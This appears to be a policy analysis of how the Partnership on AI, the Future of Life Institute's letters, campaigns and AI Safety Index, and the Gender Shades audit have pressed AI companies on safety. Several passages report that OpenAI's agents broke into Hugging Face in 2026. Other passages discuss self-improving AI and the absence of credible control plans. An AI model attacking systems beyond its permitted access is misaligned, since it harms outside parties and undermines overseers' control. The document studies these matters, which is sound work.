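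| High | 7 to 12 | Explaining how users can give feedback; disclosing resources set aside for research on social effects |

The activities that most developers had adopted were cheap, and some also benefited the developers. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback to help train the next model. The simple model of a company's choice predicts this when nobody imposes a penalty and few people are watching. Nobody reported incidents systematically to an outside body, although the Partnership had launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020. Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that policymakers may need to make rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

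The ratings measure whether a developer does something, not how well. They also rely on published evidence, so a company that shares information privately may score too low. The review built on the 2023 guidance but wasn't a direct test of it.

A follow-up, the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), found more progress. The leading developers made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and breaches of policy. The rest of the field made only limited progress in reporting incidents. Developers do report child sexual abuse material, but the public still cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse or serious incidents are. The two reviews are hard to compare exactly because the later one covered 13 developers and 19 activities. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026)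 lists the 13, which include Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time.

By contrast, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that developers were especially secretive about how people use their models and the effects of that use. Both results could be right if a few leaders have improved while the field as a whole has become more closed. But the index covers many more kinds of information than the Partnership's reviews do, so the fall in its average is weak evidence about any one practice.

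### The progress hub

On 6 July 2026 the Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and the results. It will open to the public in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said that the field has enough principles but lacks proof (Partnership on AI, 2026). An annual report will assess the organisations' records, and a working group from inside and outside the Partnership will guide the method.

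The hub will give outsiders one place to look, but organisations write their own entries, and those with something to hide have less reason to contribute. The Partnership named BBC StoryWorks and a programme of the think tank New America as early contributors, neither of which develops frontier models. The hub's value will depend on the annual report. If staff check the entries and note which developers have left theirs blank, the hub could put pressure on companies.

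### The departures of 2020

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership agreeing to one.

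Terah Lyons, then the executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running projects for only two years. She said companies had already made small changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She declined to name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness, which made her claim of influence impossible to check. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where a position from it would do most good.

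The Partnership could take a firm position, as it did when it opposed using algorithms to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Agreement on facial recognition was probably much harder because Amazon and Microsoft were among the technology's best-known sellers. Both companies temporarily stopped selling it to US police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. The Partnership had not asked for this, and public anger seems to have brought it about within weeks.

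Some later evidence supports Lyons. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's advice on the treatment of data workers, and Meta cited the Partnership's advice on publishing research when it released a model. It also traces the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which runs a technical standard for recording where a file came from, to conversations among partners in 2019. This is the Partnership's own account of its influence, but unlike Lyons, it names companies and dates. But the finding that developers made significant progress only where it suited their business supports Access Now.

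Baidu, which had joined the Partnership as its first Chinese company in October 2018, also left in 2020, for reasons largely unrelated to Access Now's complaint. The Partnership then had no major Chinese developer among its members.

### Which developers are in it

The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the partners, but not Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. Seven of the 13 developers in the 2026 review are partners. The Partnership has continued to grow, but the five organisations it welcomed in one 2026 announcement, including a law firm and a research institute, were not frontier developers.

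Membership of the Partnership does not reliably show whether a developer follows its guidance. Anthropic is not on the member list, yet one of its staff helped draft the 2023 guidance, and Pratt and Tanjaya cited Anthropic's reports on how people use its models as an example for others to build on.

Among civil society groups, the ACLU and the Future of Life Institute are still partners. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the recent list. Their absence leaves the Partnership with fewer of the groups most willing to oppose its corporate members, but it does not show that they shared Access Now's objections.

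### What consensus can yield

The Partnership does best on coordination problems, such as agreeing a common format for recording where an image came from. It does less well on the reporting of serious incidents, because a company that reports alone risks lawsuits and bad headlines, while rivals that keep quiet look safer than they are.

A body that wants to keep every member can ask for no more than the least willing one will accept. Suppose five developers would leave if safety measures cost them more than 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively. A measure costing 2 keeps all five, and they spend 10 in total. A measure costing 6 loses two members, but the remaining three spend 18. Keeping every member therefore means much less total effort on safety. It may still be the right choice when the least careful developer poses the main danger, because that developer would be the first to leave a stricter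 body.

In practice a company doesn't need to resign, since it can support strong advice and then ignore it, which attracts less attention. But a campaign group's name on the list of partners lends the companies credibility, and if they change nothing, the group gets nothing in return. This may be why the resignation on principle came from a human rights group.

Advice that companies ignore can still have some effect. Journalists and graders can use it as a standard for judging a company whose own staff may have helped to write it. Legislators can also borrow its tested wording, and the Partnership contributed to the EU's Code of Practice. Both uses depend on people outside the Partnership to put pressure on companies.

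The Partnership could apply more pressure itself. Its board already approves every new partner and could make following certain recommendations a condition of staying. But companies provided 53% of its income in 2025 and hold half the seats on that board, so a strict rule would be hard to pass and expensive to enforce. Publishing each developer's record by name would be easier, but the headline results of the 2026 review divide developers into "practice leaders" and the rest of the field, so those that lag behind avoid most of the embarrassment.

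## The Future of Life Institute's grants, letters and campaigns

The Future of Life Institute has no corporate members to lose, so it can ask for things that AI companies refuse. It cannot make them agree, so it tries to influence them indirectly. Its grants pay for safety research, which can make precautions cheaper for every developer. Its open letters carry well-known signatures, so an engineer or minister who raises the same worry seems less eccentric. It also campaigns to turn public unease into votes and laws, which would make penalties for carelessness more likely.

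### Research grants and early principles

The institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and circulated an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Signing was easy for companies too, because the letter asked for more research and did not ask anyone to hold back a product.

Musk gave $10 million for such research. In its first round of grants, the institute divided $7 million among 37 projects, an average of about $190,000 each, and in 2021 it announced a further $25 million programme with money from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. Some of the researchers would presumably have found other funding, but grants produce work that others can read and judge, unlike most advocacy.

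The institute's choice of grant recipients has caused trouble once. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, replied that the institute had learned of the newspaper's positions during checks a few months after the offer and had immediately withdrawn the grant.

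A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced 23 principles for AI development. They included cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that improve themselves. The principles were not binding, so the companies that raced each other after 2022 did not break any agreement. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most prominent researchers, signed the principles, which may have influenced those later adopted for AI by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

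In 2018 the institute drafted a letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Its signatories included Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The institute was still working on the subject in September 2026, when it co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin.

### The six-month pause

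The letter of 22 March 2023 was the first to ask companies for a real sacrifice. Published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. The letter said governments should impose the pause if companies could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also asked for outside audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research.

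The letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 signatures within two months. Fake signatures, a problem early on, may explain part of the difference.

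No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. Musk had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning, and he later launched xAI, which competes with them.

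The letter did not lead to a pause, but few of its early signatories seem to have expected one. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 of them, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

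The respondents shared a belief that development was moving too fast. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, while others hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave developers "some cover" for caution and that they had probably slowed a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. The sample was small and self-selected, and the students wrote the paper for a course. The paper is still good evidence that signing such a letter does not mean agreeing with its text, and that many people signed to attract attention, which the letter succeeded in doing.

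### From experts to voters

The institute's next big statement, a 30-word text released in October 2025, dropped the six-month limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

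The signatories now came from well outside computer science. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom the organisers sought out to reach Donald Trump's supporters. Russell signed too, and argued that the statement was not calling for a ban "in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures. Whether that is right depends on who decides when the conditions are met. The statement didn't name a body to do this, so an opponent could reasonably read it as calling for an indefinite ban.

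In March 2026 the institute organised a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles, although the news agency AFP counted 34. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence almost word for word and opposes systems that can improve or copy themselves without human control. Other principles address more familiar complaints. They call for chatbots to be tested for harm to users' mental health before release, companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

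The coalition drafted the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The declaration's website lists 908 prominent individuals and 313 organisations, and more than a million members of the public had added their names by September.

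A coalition this wide has some of the same difficulty as the Partnership on AI, because its members can agree most easily on general language that few people would object to, such as AI that is "transparent, accountable, reliable". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is among the supporters, but in its own statement it backs only the "spirit" of the principles. It also asks for collective bargaining rights and a say for workers in how employers use AI, neither of which is in the declaration. The coalition is freer than the Partnership in one respect, because it does not need to keep any developer's support.

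The institute supported the declaration with a poll and an advertising campaign. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters and asked them to choose one statement from each opposing pair. Eighty per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. These answers are a poor guide to what people would accept if the safer option had drawbacks, such as more expensive products or a Chinese lead in AI.

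The institute's Protect What's Human advertisements began in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. They ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, the institute said people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five states also had Senate elections that November.

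As the public mood changed, the institute's demands grew. In September 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that it must stay under human control. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed this but wanted enforceable rules (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). He called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on self-improving AI, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

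The institute claimed some credit for the results of the November elections, which it saw as a victory for candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Kleinman (2026) wrote on its behalf in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning." But other groups spent much more. Public First, the network that Anthropic helped to fund, said it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of its 17 candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by its rival, Leading the Future, many of them in safe seats.

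The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement. The 56% also combines two issues, since someone who objects to a noisy data centre next door may have no view on superintelligence. A fair test of the advertisements would compare the change in opinion in the five states with the change in similar states where they did not run.

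### Did the letters change anything?

No laboratory was willing to pause in 2023, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all expressed support for slower development. This shift alone does not show that the institute's letters helped. Showing that requires evidence that would be surprising without the letters, such as a minister or chief executive citing one as a reason for acting. Other examples would be a signatory taking a job with power over AI policy and pursuing what the letter asked for, or opinion moving sharply just after publication with nothing else going on to explain it.

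Governments' response in 2023 offers some evidence of this kind. In May, when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement warning of extinction, Guterres said the world must take the warnings seriously. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he presented his effort as a direct response to the statement. Although the statement was not the institute's, the episode shows that an open letter can reach the head of the UN within weeks. It also shows a drawback of open letters, because Guterres treated the statement as the shared judgement of experts who disagreed deeply.

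The institute's own letter has weaker links to policy. Ian Hogarth, who signed it, later chaired the British government's taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, invited the institute to advise senators on regulation. Neither fact proves that the letter led to the appointment or the invitation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces a path from expert alarm in early 2023, through a poll in which about 60% of the public supported the six-month pause, to the British and American testing institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England that November. The order of events is consistent with this account, but something else could have caused both the alarm and the institutions.

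The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 news articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and the articles increasingly associated AI with danger. The letter came out four months into the second period, so it may have added to the trend but did not start it.

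It is even harder to credit the institute with the statements company leaders made in 2026. Anthropic published the first on 4 June, a post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, described this as a revival of the 2023 call. Anthropic's stated reasons, however, were developments inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that its engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

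The July letter from AI company employees followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) linked the alarm inside the laboratories to that incident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the letter in his newsletter as a plea after "warning shots". Anthropic cited its own research when it endorsed the letter. thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter attracted more signatures partly because it used the word "pacing" instead of "pause". If so, the 2023 letter may have hindered later appeals by associating the word "pause" with a demand that many people in the industry had rejected.

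The leaders' statements are only weak evidence that the institute's letters had a lasting effect on the industry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially puts the chance of such an effect at 50%. The chance that company leaders would call for slower development after that summer's hacks might be 90% if the letters had that effect, and still 80% if they did not, because the hacks were frightening enough by themselves. The leaders' call should then raise the person's estimate from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

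How far the leaders changed is also in dispute. The campaign group ControlAI titled its response *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. In November 2026 Tegmark and Aguirre signed a statement against Anthropic alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out their case that Anthropic was warning the public about self-improving AI while telling prospective investors that its own progress towards it was a competitive advantage. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed that Claude now wrote over 90% of its own code. Since the institute was accusing Anthropic of driving the race, it could hardly claim to have won the company over.

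The letters probably played a modest role. They spread the idea of slowing down years before most executives would defend it, and they made the subject respectable for officials who needed somebody to consult. The hacks and the companies' own data then probably determined when executives spoke up. Some experimental evidence supports the first part of this account. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe. But survey responses to headlines are weak evidence of what influences decisions in boardrooms.

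### Advertising and distraction

Some critics think the warnings help AI companies, because an executive who says a product could end civilisation also tells investors that it is powerful. In its coverage of the 2023 debate, Columbia Journalism Review reported the suspicion that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a related complaint from Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, that some prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused them without a letter. This complaint applies best to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised the institute's letter.

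*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. The institute's leaders blame the companies for appealing to both audiences. Their complaint about Anthropic's message to investors is a good answer to the charge that they serve the industry. It also partly confirms the critics' point, because it describes a company presenting the same capability as both a danger and a selling point.

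Another objection is that a focus on distant dangers draws attention away from present ones. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender criticised the 2023 letter, which had cited a well-known paper they co-wrote on the harms of language models. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". *Nature* argued in an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that fearmongering about existential risk was not constructive.

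Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about catastrophic risk did not become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, and on the whole remained much more worried about those harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the idea that individuals who worry more about one risk must worry less about another, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats it as an open question whether warnings about catastrophic risk divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

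The 2023 letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but its proposed remedy was aimed at future systems. The 2026 declaration answers the objection much more fully, with principles on children, privacy, addiction and AI monopolies. Whittaker endorsed it, which suggests that the earlier disagreement was partly about priorities and that a longer list of demands could settle it.

### Rivals abroad

The institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say its demands would slow American innovation and let China take the lead. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports that Trump made a version of this argument after the Hugging Face attack. He said he was looking at controls but did not want American companies to come second to a country with "virtually no controls".

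The Internet Governance Project argues more carefully that a pause would need every major government and company to join, and that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Detecting cheating would require intrusive inspection of computing facilities around the world. Even then, nobody could force a country as large as the United States or China to comply. The group accepts that research on verification may help, but thinks the hard part is getting rival states to commit.

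In its 2023 letter, the institute called for a pause that included all key actors, and it has never asked one country to stop alone. Aguirre's proposal to bar unsafe companies from national markets would give foreign developers who want customers abroad a reason to comply, but it would have little effect on a military project with no customers.

Another reply is that racing may be against a country's own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states become more willing to cooperate as they come to fear losing control of AI. Suppose leading the race is worth 50 to a country, and racing adds a 5% chance of losing control. If its leaders count that disaster as a loss of 500, the expected loss is 25 and they will race. If they count it as a loss of 2,000, the expected loss is 100, and they would do better to stop even if nobody forced them to. On this view, warnings matter because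 they change how bad leaders think the disaster would be. But the warnings would have to persuade Chinese leaders as well as American ones, and most of the institute's recent campaigning has been aimed at Americans.

### Who speaks for the public

The Future of Life Institute is unelected, and a letter signed by scientists, billionaires and a duke is an odd way to decide the future of a technology. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference". The same criticism applies to any group that uses famous names to press for a law, even if most people want that law.

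The institute responds by citing public support and the political range of its signatories. In polling released with the 2025 statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. Tegmark has stressed how unusual it is for Bannon and progressive groups to sign the same text. The declaration says that decisions about AI's role in transforming society need democratic support, and that neither companies nor governments should make them by decree.

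Polls and signatures show that a demand is popular in general terms, but they don't give the organisation behind it a mandate to write the details. The institute chose the wording, the poll questions and the states for its advertisements. A legislature can correct for this by hearing other groups before it acts. Some politicians, whom voters can remove if they disagree, have already taken up the demand. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

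## Grading companies in public

An open letter makes the same demand of every company, so it neither credits careful developers nor puts extra pressure on careless ones. The Future of Life Institute also grades developers individually. It has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, with letter grades like those used in American schools. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) explains that competition may reward profit over safety, and that making companies' practices visible and comparable creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In the simple model of a company's choice, the institute is trying to raise r, the reputational loss a company avoids by being careful.

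### How the Index works

The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. In April they sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

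Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in every domain they covered. They graded against a written standard instead of ranking the companies, so in principle all nine could earn an A. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute wanted them to be free to stress what they thought most important, and it accepts that this makes the grades less consistent. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

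The table shows Anthropic's grades, with the number that each letter stands for.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether danger thresholds are measurable | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling future systems | D+ | 1.3 |
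| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The reviewers' own weights cannot explain the difference, because they apply only within a domain. The difference probably comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores but seems to round each one down when converting it to a letter, so anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7 becomes a C+. Anthropic's overall 2.66 is therefore a C+, although it is much closer to a B-. Averaging the six values gives too low a score for all nine companies, which would be very unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest grade.

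Equal weighting also lets a good grade in one domain make up for a bad one in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety, which covers keeping control of very powerful systems. That is reasonable in a measure of general diligence. But a company with excellent documents and no means of controlling its models could still do well overall, so anyone mainly worried about catastrophe should look at the existential safety grades, where no company did better than a D+.

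### Four editions compared

Seven experts graded six companies in the first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University. The next two editions were the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
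|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
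| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The top three companies have kept the same order through three different panels, with gaps of at least 0.2 between them. That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic does best on what the Index measures.

A change of 0.1 in a company's score from one edition to the next shows very little about the company. If seven people grade every domain and one is replaced by someone who marks a full letter lower throughout, every company's score falls by a seventh of a point, or 0.14, even if no company has changed anything. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on military work and major safety incidents. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in that period because its score fell by 0.03, which took it across the 2.3 boundary.

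A gap of 0.1 between two companies in the same edition means slightly more, because a strict reviewer is strict with both. It could still come from one or two people's choice of weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but outsiders therefore cannot work out how much the panel disagreed. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming reviewers.

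Even large changes can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek's staff with speaking out more about risk, but a company's safety practices probably do not change that fast. Unchanged scores can also mislead. Since the December 2025 edition, the institute's panel has raised Anthropic's grade in four domains and lowered it in two, leaving the total almost unchanged. One of the four, safety frameworks, rose from C+ to B- even though a reviewer wrote in the same edition that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and the single grade covers both how thorough a framework is and how firmly it binds the company.

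The grades also go out of date. The July 2026 edition was still the latest in mid-November, according to the Future of Life Institute's website. OpenAI's C therefore does not reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Whose standards

Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both are in the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weights the ten equally, each counts for a sixtieth of the overall score, so going from an F to an A on one of them adds 4/60, or about 0.07, grade points.

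That is a small effect, and reviewers seem to have given these indicators even less weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it received a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba and xAI, which did neither. The survey indicator is defensible as a measure of openness. The statement indicator is harder to defend, and the institute would lose little by dropping it, because a company could take great care and still disagree with a ban on superintelligence.

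The choice of reviewers may also affect the grades. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, and the Index grades companies on how they respond to such laws. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing that bill, though Revanur may not have graded that domain, since not every reviewer covered all six. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Stuart Russell has signed several of the institute's letters. The institute said in 2025 that it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, presumably meaning ties to the companies. Most of the panel are academics, but it includes no prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk. It probably gives every company lower grades than a panel less worried about such risk would. It has less obvious reason to favour one developer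 over another, except on policy, where Anthropic backed SB 53 and OpenAI did not.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Anyone can download and adapt Mistral's models, so businesses can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, because a company can do little to prevent this once the model is public. But that indicator also measures a real danger, since criminals can adapt the models too and easily remove the safeguards. A company with open models can also still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and had not published it two years later.

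The institute has conceded that the Index suits some countries better than others. In July 2025 it noted that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in China, where companies rely more on state rules. It now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law.

The most serious limitation is that companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure, has to assume official reports are true, and cannot assess some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. It also calls benchmark results a floor, because they miss harms such as psychological dependence on chatbots. An outside group without legal powers could hardly avoid these problems, but they mean a company can improve its grade by publishing more, even if it becomes no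 safer.

Other groups rate the same companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, assessed 12 companies in July 2025 on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The institute's newsletter, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, reported that SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and found risk management weak or very weak at every company. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Index takes its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's reviewers do their own scoring. The Index also draws on a third rating, AI Lab Watch, which is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. He had not updated it between September 2025 and the Index's July 2026 edition.

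### The Gender Shades audit

The best-measured case of public grading in AI is older and much narrower. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well on them while failing on many darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, chosen because many of their legislators were women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

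All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017, without saying which company had which result, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time, so the audit was not entirely independent of the companies it covered, though its results reflected badly on Microsoft too.

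In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. At Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, those rates were 31.4% and 22.5%, close to the named companies' original rates. The named companies did not have the test photographs, so they could not simply have tuned their products to pass.

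The comparison has weaknesses. It includes only two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, and the researchers did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its technology and Kairos because it had discussed the first audit in public. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Still, the named companies improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted, and did so within months, which is hard to explain without the audit.

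### What companies changed after an Index edition

Each edition of the Index since July 2025 has included advice for individual companies, which makes it possible to check what they did next.

| What the institute asked for | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish full whistleblowing policies (July 2025) | Anthropic had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. xAI had not |
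| Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul (July 2025) | Not published |
| Every company to publish a first plan for controlling human-level AI (July 2025) | Reviewers found no credible plan |
| Meta to answer the survey (December 2025) | Answered |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable (December 2025) | Thresholds still rarely used numbers |
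| OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws (December 2025) | Reviewers still found both fairly hostile to safety regulation |

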